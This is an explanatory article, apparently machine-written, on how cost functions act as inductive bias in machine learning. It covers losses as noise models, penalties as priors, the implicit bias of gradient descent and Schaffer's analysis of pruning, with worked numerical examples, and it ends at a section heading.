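# Cost functions as inductive bias, and whether any learning objective is best

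## What are a cost function and an inductive bias?

In machine learning, a computer program works out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. A spam filter, for example, learns a rule for sorting new emails from emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree about new cases, so the program needs some way to choose one. Much of that choice is determined by the cost function, also called the learning objective, which is the number that training is designed to minimize. Anything that favours one rule over others when several fit the examples is called an inductive bias.

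Researchers have proposed many cost functions, and they often report that a new one beats an old one. Such a result could mean that the new cost function is better in general, or that it happens to suit the problems in the test.

### The parts of a learner

In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos divides every learning program, or "learner", into representation, evaluation and optimisation. Representation determines which rules the learner can produce. Each of these rules is a hypothesis, and together they form the hypothesis space. One learner may consider only straight lines, and another only decision trees, which put a case through a series of tests until it reaches a "leaf" that holds the answer. A learner can't learn a rule outside its hypothesis space, however many examples it sees.

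The cost function evaluates each hypothesis by giving it a single number, its cost, so that the learner can rank the hypotheses. Optimisation is the search for a hypothesis with a low cost. Trying every hypothesis is rarely practical, so most learners start with one and change it in small steps that lower the cost. In a neural network, the hypotheses differ in the values of the weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. The usual search method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes which small change to the weights would lower the cost fastest and then makes that change.

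Many cost functions have this form:

J(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ R(h)

Here h is a hypothesis and n is the number of training examples. The i-th example consists of an input xᵢ and its right answer yᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is what the hypothesis predicts for that input. The loss, ℓ, measures how bad that prediction is. Σᵢ adds up the losses over all the examples, and dividing by n gives the average. R(h) is the penalty, or regulariser, which depends only on the hypothesis, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree or the sum of the squared weights in a network. The designer chooses λ (lambda), which is zero or more, to set how much the penalty counts relative to the fit.

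Changing λ can change which model has the lower cost on the same data. Suppose R counts the leaves of a tree, and one tree has 40 leaves and an average loss of 0.02, while another has 5 leaves and an average loss of 0.05. When λ is 0.001, their costs are 0.060 and 0.055, so the small tree has the lower cost. When λ is 0.0001, their costs are 0.024 and 0.0505, so the large tree does.

The designer has just as much freedom in choosing the loss. *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, requires only that a loss be zero for a perfect prediction and grow as the prediction moves away from the truth. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Squared error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer. Cross-entropy applies to learners that output probabilities, and is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the right answer.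 Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, count the shape of the loss among the design choices that affect which function training produces.

### The training cost and the final score

The builder of a spam filter wants few mistakes on next month's email, not a low J for its own sake. The evaluation measure scores those mistakes. It uses different data from the cost function, and often a different formula.

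The difference in data is unavoidable because the learner has only its training set. Ideally it would minimise the risk, which is the average loss over everything that the source of the emails could produce. Instead it minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training set, and the two can differ greatly. Domingos illustrates this problem, called overfitting, with a learner that outputs a rule with 100% accuracy on the training data and 50% on new data, when it could have output one with 75% on both. Overfitting is one reason for putting a penalty in the cost, and the main reason for testing a learner on examples outside its training set.

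Designers choose to use different formulas for training and evaluation, usually for practical reasons. They judge speech recognition by the share of words it gets wrong, and image classifiers by the share of images they get wrong. Error counts like these make poor training costs for a neural network. A slight change to one weight usually changes no prediction, so the count stays the same and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Cross-entropy responds to every slight change, so designers train on it and report accuracy. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter from a draft of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes machine learning as indirect because the designer lowers a cost J in the hope that a performance measure P will improve.

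Minimising cross-entropy doesn't always minimise mistakes. Suppose two filters each classify ten emails. Filter A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, while filter B gives it 0.99 on nine emails and 0.4 on the tenth. A gets all ten right and B gets nine, but the average cross-entropy is about 0.51 for A and 0.10 for B. A learner that minimises cross-entropy would therefore pick B, even though a user who counts mistakes would prefer A.

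*Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives a reason for caution about writing the user's priorities into the loss, for instance by penalizing a missed cancer more than a false alarm. The paper separates learning what distinguishes the cases from choosing a prediction based on what was learned. A loss with the user's priorities built in is meant to improve the choice, but it also changes how much the machine gains by learning, and can reduce that gain. It is therefore sometimes good design to train with a cost function that differs from the evaluation measure. Because the two can differ, a claim that one objective beats another is incomplete without the measure used to compare them.

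### What "bias" means here

The standard definition of inductive bias comes from Tom Mitchell's 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Saying that a program prefers one generalization means only that its design ranks that generalization above others.

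*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) illustrates the idea with toy blocks. A learner has to find out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. If its bias favours size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If its bias favours shape, it concludes that cubes are. Both rules fit the two examples, but they make opposite predictions for a small blue sphere.

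Gordon and Desjardins also widen Mitchell's definition of bias to include agreement with the examples. The penalty is an inductive bias under either definition, because R(h) does not depend on the answers in the data. The loss may count as one under only the wider definition. If several hypotheses fit every example perfectly, the loss is zero for all of them and cannot separate them. But data are often noisy, and then perhaps no hypothesis in the space fits perfectly. In that case, the loss determines whether one large miss is worse than many small ones, which the examples do not settle, so it is an inductive bias even under Mitchell's narrower definition.

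Inductive bias can come from the hypothesis space and the search procedure as well as the cost function. A limited hypothesis space excludes some answers. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this a restriction bias, and contrasts it with a "soft" inductive bias, which keeps every hypothesis available but ranks some above others. A penalty is a soft bias. The search procedure can add bias when several hypotheses tie for the lowest cost, because its route determines which one the learner reaches. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, with no apparent sacrifice of fit for simplicity, and still predict well. Something must be selecting among the perfect fits, although nobody explicitly designed the learning algorithm to do so.

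Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean a kind of error. *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, by Dietterich and Kong, compares the two senses. A learner's statistical bias at a given input is its average prediction for that input, after training on many different training sets of the same size, minus the true value. In the paper's example, a learner that fits straight lines to a sine wave is wrong at every bump, and the error at each bump has the same direction whichever training set it gets. Variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around their average.

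A stronger inductive bias can raise or lower statistical bias, depending on whether it is correct. Dietterich and Kong ran C4.5, a decision-tree program, on an artificial problem with slanted boundaries between six classes, which such trees represent badly. It averaged 2,834 errors on the test points, 1,788 from statistical bias and 1,046 from variance. They then strengthened the program's inductive bias towards small trees by requiring at least 25 training examples in every leaf. Errors from variance fell to 195, but errors from statistical bias rose to 4,281, bringing the total to 4,476. *How to Shift Bias* analyses a model in which the strongest possible inductive bias minimises statistical bias if it is correct and maximises it if it is incorrect.

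In law and in the news, bias means prejudice or unfair treatment. In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, Emory and Grossman (2026) use a die weighted to land on six to distinguish this from a mere tendency. A gambler who slips the die into a game is cheating, but students who openly build the same die for a class exercise that rewards sixes are not. An inductive bias is a tendency of this kind, so the term does not imply unfairness. It can still contribute to unfair results. Hellström and colleagues conclude that bias inside the learning process may or may not affect social discrimination by the finished system, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better.

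### Why the data leave the answer open

A learner needs an inductive bias however carefully it uses the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough to count through. It uses arithmetic modulo 19, which works like a clock face with the hours 0 to 18, so that 19 is 0 again and 20 is 1. An unknown function takes each of these 19 numbers to one of the same 19 numbers. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes.

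Most people would guess the identity, f₁(x) = x, and answer 0. Now consider

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The product is zero when x is 4, 8 or 11, so f₂ fits all three observations just as well as f₁. At 0 the product is −352. Adding 361, which is 19 × 19 and so equals 0 modulo 19, gives 9, which is what the cubic predicts.

The data also allow answers other than 0 and 9. Sixteen inputs remain unseen, and each could go to any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. For each of the 19 values, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions send the input 0 to that value. A learner that began by treating all functions as equally likely would therefore still give each answer a probability of 1/19 after seeing the data. This count is a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that, under stated conditions, all learners do equally well on average when every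 target is weighted equally.

Class size and fit to the data do not favour f₁ over f₂. f₁ is a straight line, and there are only 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀ on this clock, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. A hypothesis from a small class is less likely to have fitted the data by luck, but f₂ also belongs to a class of 361, which Ebtekar and colleagues construct by taking every function of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class has exactly one member that passes through all three points. A learner that uses the straight lines does well if the target is f₁ and badly if it is f₂, and the reverse is true of a learner that uses the other class.

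The second class looks rigged, and the three researchers acknowledge that they took its leading terms from f₂. But we suspect it only because we know how people came up with it or because we already prefer straight lines, and neither reason comes from the three data points. Preferring low-degree polynomials isn't a safe general rule either. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function that equals 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others, which is easy to describe but which low-degree polynomials fit terribly.

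Checking hypotheses against held-out examples lets a learner reject wrong ones, but it gives the learner no basis for choosing what to try next. If the learner draws at random from the hypotheses that fit its training examples until one also fits the held-out examples, that hypothesis is still random on all other inputs. A larger data set doesn't remove the problem. Domingos considers yes-or-no questions about 100 binary features. A million examples leave 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ cases with no known answer, and without some further assumption no method beats a coin flip on them.

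A learner therefore needs an inductive bias to predict anything, though having one guarantees very little. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, point out that among the generalisations that fit the data, at least one gets every new case wrong. On the 19-hour clock, whatever the true function is, about 42% of the candidates (18¹⁶ of 19¹⁶) are wrong on all sixteen unseen inputs.

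### Merit or match

Schaffer (1993), in *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, used a coin to separate two ways in which a method can improve. Someone flips an unfair coin a number of times and predicts that the next flip will show whichever side has come up more often. Changing the method to predict heads whenever at least a third of the flips were heads helps with coins that favour heads but hurts with coins that favour tails. Doubling the number of flips before predicting makes a correct prediction more likely for any unfair coin.

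The same test applies to cost functions. Take two learners that differ only in their cost functions, A and B, and compare them on one evaluation measure across domains. A domain here is a source of problems, described by how likely each target and each kind of noise is. If A scores at least as well as B in every domain, and better in some, then A has a merit of its own, as the extra flips do. If A scores better in some domains and B in others, then A is like the lowered threshold for heads, and a list of the domains where A won mostly reflects which ones someone chose to test. Schaffer put methods of avoiding overfitting in this second class. The question for learning objectives in general is whether one of them does well through a merit it has in every domain, or because its bias suits the domain at hand.

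## How does a cost function favour some answers over others?

Suppose a learner has to summarise five measurements, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, with one number. Any number is allowed and there is no penalty term, so the answer depends only on the loss. Minimising squared error gives 4, minimising absolute error gives 2, and minimising the largest single error gives 6.5.

| Guess | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors | Largest error |
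|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 82 | 16 | 8 |
| 6.5 | 113.25 | 23.5 | 5.5 |

These answers are the median (2), the mean (4) and the midrange (6.5), which is halfway between the smallest and largest values. The sum of squared errors has slope 2Σᵢ(c − yᵢ) at a guess c, which is zero when the misses above and below cancel, and this happens at the mean. For absolute error, moving the guess slightly to the right adds the same small amount to the total for each measurement on its left and subtracts it for each measurement on its right. The total is therefore lowest at the median, with equally many measurements on each side. The largest error depends only on the two extremes, so it is lowest at the midrange. If the last measurement had been 102 instead of 12, the mean would be 22 and the midrange 51.5, but the median would still be 2.

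We can't tell from the five numbers alone which answer is right. That depends on whether the 12 is a freak reading or is as informative as the others, which depends on how the errors arise.

### Losses as noise models

Suppose each measurement is the true value plus random noise, and a noise model gives a probability density p(e) to each possible error e. Any guess at the true value implies an error for each measurement. The likelihood of the guess is the product of the densities of these errors, and the method of maximum likelihood picks the guess with the highest likelihood. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and negating it turns the maximum into a minimum, so the method minimises a sum of losses, where the loss for an error e is −log p(e).

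Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives the two commonest losses for numerical predictions in this way. Gaussian noise follows the familiar bell curve:

p(e) = exp(−e²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)), so −log p(e) = e²/2σ² + constant.

The constant and the factor 1/2σ² do not change which guess is best, so this is squared error. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and makes large errors much less rare:

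p(e) = exp(−|e|/b) / 2b, so −log p(e) = |e|/b + constant.

This is absolute error. If σ and b are both 1, an error of 10 has a density e⁻⁵⁰ times that of a zero error under Gaussian noise, but e⁻¹⁰ times under Laplace noise. A guess of 2 leaves an error of 10 on the last measurement. An error that large is so improbable under Gaussian noise that the best guess moves up to 4, but under Laplace noise it can stay at 2.

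Uniform noise makes every error between −a and a equally likely and errors outside that range impossible. A guess has likelihood (1/(2a))ⁿ if all n errors are within the range, and zero otherwise. If a is unknown, the likelihood is highest at the smallest a for which some guess keeps all the errors within the range. For the five measurements, that a is 5.5, and the only such guess is 6.5. Minimising the largest error is therefore maximum likelihood for uniform noise of unknown width. If a is known and larger than 5.5, all guesses in a range centred on the midrange tie for the highest likelihood.

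Cross-entropy fits the same scheme, because adding it up over the examples gives the negative log likelihood of all the labels.

All these noise models add an error to the true value. In other problems the noise multiplies the true value, and then the ratio of prediction to truth matters more than the difference. *Ratio-based Loss Functions* (Helgerth and Christmann, 2026) gives the example of calculating a dose of medicine from body weight. An error of 2 kg may be irrelevant for an adult who weighs 80 kg, but it makes the dose 25% too high for a child who weighs 8 kg and was recorded as 10 kg. No useful loss based on the difference can treat equal percentage errors equally. Scaling the prediction and the truth together changes the difference but not the percentage error, so such a loss would have to be the same for every error. Squared error between logarithms does treat equal percentage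 errors equally, and it corresponds to noise whose logarithm is Gaussian.

A designer can use squared error without assuming Gaussian noise. Berzal also shows that the mean minimises expected squared error whatever the shape of the noise, so squared error suits anyone who wants to predict the mean. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, give counterexamples to the common belief that a squared-error term implies Gaussian noise. In these, the noise has a Laplace or a Poisson-like distribution, but the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is still the solution of a least-squares problem with a suitable penalty.

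### The ranking changes with the noise

If the noise is symmetric, the mean, median and midrange all estimate the same true value, and their variances show which comes closest on average. Under uniform noise, the variances of the mean and midrange have simple formulas. For large samples of size n, the median's variance is 1/(4n f(0)²), where f(0) is the density of the noise at its centre. Laplace noise with scale b has f(0) = 1/(2b), so the median's variance is b²/n, half the mean's variance of 2b²/n. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has f(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is π/2 times the mean's.

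| Noise | Mean (squared error) | Median (absolute error) | Midrange (largest error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance σ² | **σ²/n** | πσ²/2n | about π²σ²/(24 ln n) |
| Laplace, scale b | 2b²/n | **b²/n** | about 0.82b², however large n is |
| Uniform on [−a, a] | a²/3n | about a²/n | **2a²/((n+1)(n+2))** |

In each row, the loss derived from that row's noise gives the lowest variance, shown in bold. The median needs about 57% more data than the mean to be equally accurate under Gaussian noise, while the mean needs twice as much data as the median under Laplace noise. With 20 measurements and uniform noise, the midrange has variance 2a²/(21 × 22) = a²/231 and the mean has variance a²/60, which is 3.85 times as large. Under Laplace noise, the midrange does not improve with more data, because it depends only on the extremes and more measurements keep producing new ones.

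Each of these three losses is the best under one kind of noise and worse under the other two, so by the test taken from Schaffer's coin, they differ in how well they suit the noise rather than in overall merit. If the noise is skewed, as incomes are, the mean and median of the true distribution differ, and which loss is better depends first on which of the two the user wants.

### Penalties as priors

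The loss describes the noise, and a penalty can describe which hypotheses are plausible to begin with. A prior gives each hypothesis a probability before the data arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after the data arrive is proportional to its likelihood times its prior. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−log P(h | data) = Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h) − log P(h) + constant.

The sum is the total loss, and −log P(h) acts as the penalty. The hypothesis with the lowest total loss is the most probable one given the data, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

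A Gaussian prior on each weight, centred on zero with variance τ², gives the penalty Σw²/(2τ²). A Laplace prior gives a penalty proportional to Σ|w|. If the prior is Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², minimising the average squared error over n examples plus λΣw² gives the most probable weights when λ = σ²/(nτ²). The penalty should therefore count for more when the data are noisier or the prior is narrower, and for less when there are more data.

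The two penalties favour different answers. Adding k times c² to the sum of squared errors for the five measurements makes the best guess 20/(5 + k), which is 2 when k is 5 and 0.44 when k is 40. It approaches zero as k grows but never reaches it. Adding k times |c| instead makes the best guess 4 − k/10 for k up to 40, which is 2 when k is 20. From 40 onwards, the best guess is exactly zero. With many weights, an absolute penalty therefore tends to set all but a few to zero, while a squared penalty shrinks them all without setting any to zero.

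The effect also depends on which quantity the penalty applies to. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse a model that multiplies two trained weights, w and θ, to get the coefficient β of a feature. They were interested in shortcuts, features that predict the answer in the training data but may fail elsewhere. When two of their constants are set to 1, the trained coefficient has size

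|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂))) / (1 + λ₄),

where a is the strength of the feature's relation to the answer, μ is an ordinary squared penalty on both weights, λ₂ is an extra squared penalty on w, and λ₄ is a squared penalty on β. With a = 1 and μ = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.9 without the extra penalties. Setting λ₂ to 9.9 removes the feature completely, but setting λ₄ to 9.9 leaves a coefficient of 0.083. The penalty on w has this effect because the cheapest way to split β between two weights costs an amount proportional to |β|, so squared penalties on the weights add up to an absolute penalty on their product. Experiments by Wang and colleagues with small neural networks supported the predicted difference.

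A penalty on the length of a hypothesis's description is also a prior. An efficient code gives an item of probability P a codeword of about −log₂ P bits, so a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe has an implied prior of 2⁻ᴸ. The minimum description length method minimises the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. A rule that takes ten more bits to describe than another has 1/1024 of its prior probability, and is preferred only if it shortens the description of the data by more than ten bits. Penalties on the size of a decision tree, the kind of bias that Schaffer studied, can be interpreted similarly. The lengths depend on the code, so a code designed around the cubic on the 19-hour clock could describe that cubic in fewer bits than the straight line.

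### When a penalty is not the user's prior

Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, shows that inferring someone's beliefs from the penalty they chose can give the wrong answer. The most probable value is only one way to summarise what is known after seeing the data. Another is the posterior mean, the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities, which has the lowest expected squared error. Gribonval proved that when the noise is Gaussian, the posterior mean under any prior also solves a penalised least-squares problem, but the penalty is generally not minus the logarithm of that prior.

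A signal that is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, shows how far apart the two can be. If someone observes it with Gaussian noise of variance t and reads the value y, the posterior mean is tanh(y/t), which lies between −1 and 1. Minimising (z − y)²/2t plus the following penalty gives the same answer:

R(z) = ½[(1 + z) log(1 + z) + (1 − z) log(1 − z)] − z²/2t.

When t is 2, the actual prior rules out z = 0, yet this penalty is lowest there. Anyone who read the penalty as minus the logarithm of a prior would wrongly conclude that zero was the most likely signal.

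The formula for R also contains the noise variance t, which a description of the signal alone should not contain. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, proves that no single penalty gives the exact posterior mean at two different noise levels for any prior confined to a bounded region, unless the prior puts all its probability on one point. For Gaussian priors, which are unbounded, one squared penalty works at every noise level. The error from reusing a penalty at another noise level can be small. For the −1 or 1 signal, Liu used the penalty for variance 2 on data with variance 3, and the mean squared error rose by about 0.0026.

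A penalty still favours some answers over others in these cases, but we cannot infer from it what its user believes about the world.

### Prior beliefs in neural cost functions

For one class of neural networks, researchers have worked out the matching prior exactly. Isomura and Friston (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Neural Networks to Characterize Their Cost Functions*, studied models of biological networks in which the activity of the neurons and the strengths of their connections both change so as to lower the same cost. They showed that this cost is mathematically equivalent to variational free energy, a quantity from Bayesian statistics:

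F = E_Q[−ln P(o, s) + ln Q(s)].

Here o stands for the inputs and s for their hidden causes. P is a model of how causes produce inputs, including a prior on the causes. Q is the current estimate of the causes, and E_Q is the average under Q. F is never lower than −ln P(o), which measures how improbable the inputs are under the model. Lowering F brings Q closer to the correct Bayesian answer for that model. In this reading, the neurons' activity represents Q, and the constants in the cost function that set their firing thresholds are the logarithms of the prior probabilities.

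The same input can support different conclusions depending on the thresholds. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) used a set-up with two hidden sources, each on or off, and 32 inputs. Half of the inputs copied the first source 75% of the time and the second source otherwise. If the second source is on half the time, such an input is on with probability 0.875 when the first source is on and 0.125 when it is off. Seeing one of these inputs on makes the odds that the first source is on seven times as high. The probability that the first source is on is then 87.5% with thresholds that correspond to a prior of 0.5, but about 44% with thresholds that correspond to a prior of 0.1.

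Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) state in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* that, in a related class of networks, inference and behaviour are optimal only when the network's priors equal the true ones, and are biased otherwise. This supports the view that a cost function performs well when it suits its domain, at least within these classes.

Finding a prior that fits a network is only weak evidence, though. The 2022 paper relies on the complete class theorem, which guarantees that, for any cost function and any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no other rule beats in every case), some prior makes the decisions optimal. The paper's stronger contribution is to identify a particular prior, which yields testable predictions. The 2023 study tested some of these predictions on rat neurons grown in a dish over electrodes. The neurons came to respond selectively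 to the two sources, and drugs that raised or lowered their excitability disrupted this selectivity in a way consistent with a changed prior. The study acknowledges the objection that the free-energy principle can describe any biological data, and answers it by using responses early in training to predict later changes in the connections.

### When the choice of loss stops mattering

Some differences between losses disappear with enough data. Suppose 70% of emails of a certain kind are spam, and a filter must estimate the probability q that the next one is spam. Its expected cross-entropy is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), and its expected squared error is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². Both are lowest at q = 0.7. A loss is called strictly proper if its expected value is lowest at the true probabilities and nowhere else, whatever those probabilities are. Absolute error is not proper, because its expected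 value here is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A filter trained on it would give every such email a 100% probability of being spam.

Every strictly proper loss leads to the same answer if the data is unlimited, the model can express the true probabilities, and the search finds the minimum. Real learners rarely meet all these conditions. With limited data, two losses that would eventually lead to the same true answer can still give estimates of different accuracy, as the mean and the median do under symmetric noise. If the model cannot express the truth, two losses can lead to different answers even with unlimited data, because the wrong answer closest to the truth under one loss may not be the closest under the other.

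Fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks shows the second problem. Let the true density p be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred on −4 and 4, and let the model q be one Gaussian. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order. The forward divergence, KL(p‖q), averages log(p/q) over points drawn from p, and minimising it is the same as minimising cross-entropy. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages log(q/p) over points drawn from q. Both are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so if the model could also be a mixture of two Gaussians, minimising either one would give q = p.

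| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0, variance 17 | **0.72** | 2.10 |
| Narrow: mean 4, variance 1 | 15.3 | **0.69** |

The forward divergence favours the wide curve, which has the same mean and variance as the data. It heavily penalises a model that gives low density to points that occur, and a narrow curve gives low density to half of them. The reverse divergence favours a narrow curve on either peak. It heavily penalises a model that puts probability where the true distribution has almost none, and the wide curve is highest at zero, where its density is about 720 times the true density. The two answers would still differ with more data. A user who needs every common case covered would prefer the wide curve, while one who needs each generated example to look real would prefer a narrow one.

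### Networks that fit all their data

Large neural networks often have the opposite problem, because they can represent many functions besides the true one. Many settings of the weights then fit every training example. The loss can still affect which of these settings the learner reaches, because it determines the direction of each training step.

Take a linear model with two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and answer 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Under squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the input (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and they stop at (1, 2). This is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026),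 a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves the general result for linear least squares. A very weak squared penalty on the weights would have selected the same solution, although the cost here contains no penalty.

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. It equals log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where the margin u is the model's score multiplied by the correct label, −1 or 1. A positive margin means a correct classification. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so once a linear model classifies every example correctly, gradient descent can always lower the loss further by making the weights larger. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary between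 the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples.

This happens because the loss falls exponentially with the margin. If the weights have grown until one example has a margin of 10 and another has a margin of 20, the first has about 22,000 times as much influence on the next step. As the weights grow further, only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, still affect their direction.

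Squared error and logistic loss can therefore lead to different classifiers on the same data. Suppose the input (1, 0) has label 1 and the input (−2, −1) has label −1. Squared error is zero only when the scores are exactly 1 and −1, which gives the weights (1, −1). Logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin direction, which is (1, 0). These weights give the second example a score of −2, which is on the correct side but would incur a penalty under squared error because it is not −1. Both classifiers label both examples correctly, but they assign a new input (1, 2) to opposite classes, since the first gives it a score of −1 and the second a score of 1.

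This difference can disappear in models with many more features than examples. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that every training example then tends to become a support vector, which makes the maximum-margin and minimum-norm solutions coincide. For n examples with independent Gaussian features of equal variance, more than 10n ln n + n − 1 features are enough. With 100 examples, the two solutions are identical with a probability of at least 98% once there are more than about 4,700 features. In simulations with unequal variances, the solutions matched even where the theorem did not guarantee it.

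The evaluation measure still matters even when the training loss does not. Muthukumar and colleagues identified conditions in which minimum-norm fits classify well but predict numbers badly. The fit shrinks the useful coefficient so much that the predicted numbers are far too close to zero, but their signs are still mostly right, and classification needs only the signs.

In the logistic case, the limit depends on how the loss behaves at large margins, so losses that fall exponentially there share the same limit, however much they differ elsewhere. This matters when designers give some examples extra weight, for instance because a group is rare in the training data. Multiplying e⁻ᵘ by 10 has the same effect as lowering the margin u by ln 10, or about 2.3, which becomes negligible as margins grow. If the loss instead falls like a power of the margin, multiplying it by 10 is equivalent to dividing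 the margin by a fixed number, which matters however large the margin is. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) uses this difference and reports that such weights work better with losses of the second type in models that fit all their data. Losses that reach exactly zero at a finite margin are less well understood, and *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) lists as an open question whether they lead to the maximum margin.

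The maximum-margin result describes a limit that training approaches very slowly. In the linear case, the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the distance to the limiting direction typically falls only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues also trained a deep network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its cross-entropy on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The weights kept growing, which made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes, so each one added more to the cross-entropy. Most of the improvement in error came in the first 400 passes, after which the error was 9.1% and the network still got 0.07% of its training images wrong.

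Exact results are scarcer for networks with several layers. According to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026), earlier work established the minimum-norm result for networks with ReLUs, a common type of unit, when the training inputs are exactly at right angles to one another. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies part of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its maximum-margin result for cross-entropy follows from existing theory, but its result for squared error needs extra assumptions.

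Other work suggests that the loss matters little in large networks. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) compares cross-entropy, two of its variants and squared error in sufficiently large networks trained until the cost stops falling. With each loss, the last layer maps all training examples of a class to the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. Performance on test data is also largely identical across the losses. These results depend on both conditions, so the losses may still differ in smaller networks or with shorter training.

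The answer that training reaches depends on the search method as well as the loss. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular alternative to gradient descent, did not reach the usual maximum-margin solution on a simple data set. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) describes a similar contrast for Muon, a newer method that treats the weights as a matrix. On the same loss, gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the square root of the sum of the squared weights, while an exact version of Muon maximises it relative to the most that the matrix can stretch any input.

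## What did Schaffer show about avoiding overfitting?

Pruning is the standard way to keep a decision tree from overfitting. The learner grows a large tree that fits the training data closely, then cuts off some branches. By the early 1990s few researchers would build a tree without pruning, and many believed that it made better use of the data on any noisy problem. Schaffer set out to show that pruning is only an inductive bias, which helps or hurts depending on the domain.

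In Schaffer's coin analogy, the dispute was over whether pruning is like lowering the threshold for predicting heads or like flipping the coin more times. If a coin favours one side by 60% to 40%, predicting the side that comes up more often in nine flips picks the favoured side 73% of the time. Predicting heads whenever at least three of the nine flips are heads raises this to about 97% if the coin favours heads, but cuts it to 23% if the coin favours tails. Keeping the majority rule but doubling the flips to 18, with a random choice in a tie, gives 80% whichever side the coin favours.

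### Pruning as a choice of cost function

A tree-growing program splits the training cases by one attribute at a time, choosing splits that bring each group closer to a single class. It stops when no further split makes the groups purer, and each leaf then predicts the most common class among its training cases. If some labels are wrong, the finished tree will usually have leaves that exist only to fit those labels.

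Schaffer used the method of CART, a widely used tree-growing program. It is called cost-complexity pruning, and it gives a tree T the cost

J(T) = E(T) + αL(T),

where E(T) is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, L(T) is its number of leaves, and α (alpha) is the price of a leaf. This is average zero-one loss plus a penalty, with α in the role of λ. Suppose a branch has four leaves, and replacing it with a single leaf would cause two more mistakes among 50 training cases. The branch saves 0.04 in training error and costs 3α, so it is worth keeping only if α is below about 0.013. As α rises from zero, the tree with the lowest cost loses one branch after another until a single leaf remains. Every value of α is a different cost function, and the unpruned tree corresponds to α = 0.

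CART chooses α by tenfold cross-validation. It divides the training cases into ten parts, grows and prunes trees on nine of them, tests those trees on the tenth, and repeats this until it has tested on each part once. It then uses the α with the best combined result to select a tree from the series grown on all the cases. Schaffer compared this strategy with one that always keeps the unpruned tree. The two strategies give the same tree when cross-validation selects the unpruned one, so the comparison tested whether considering pruning is better than never pruning.

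### Simple targets and parity

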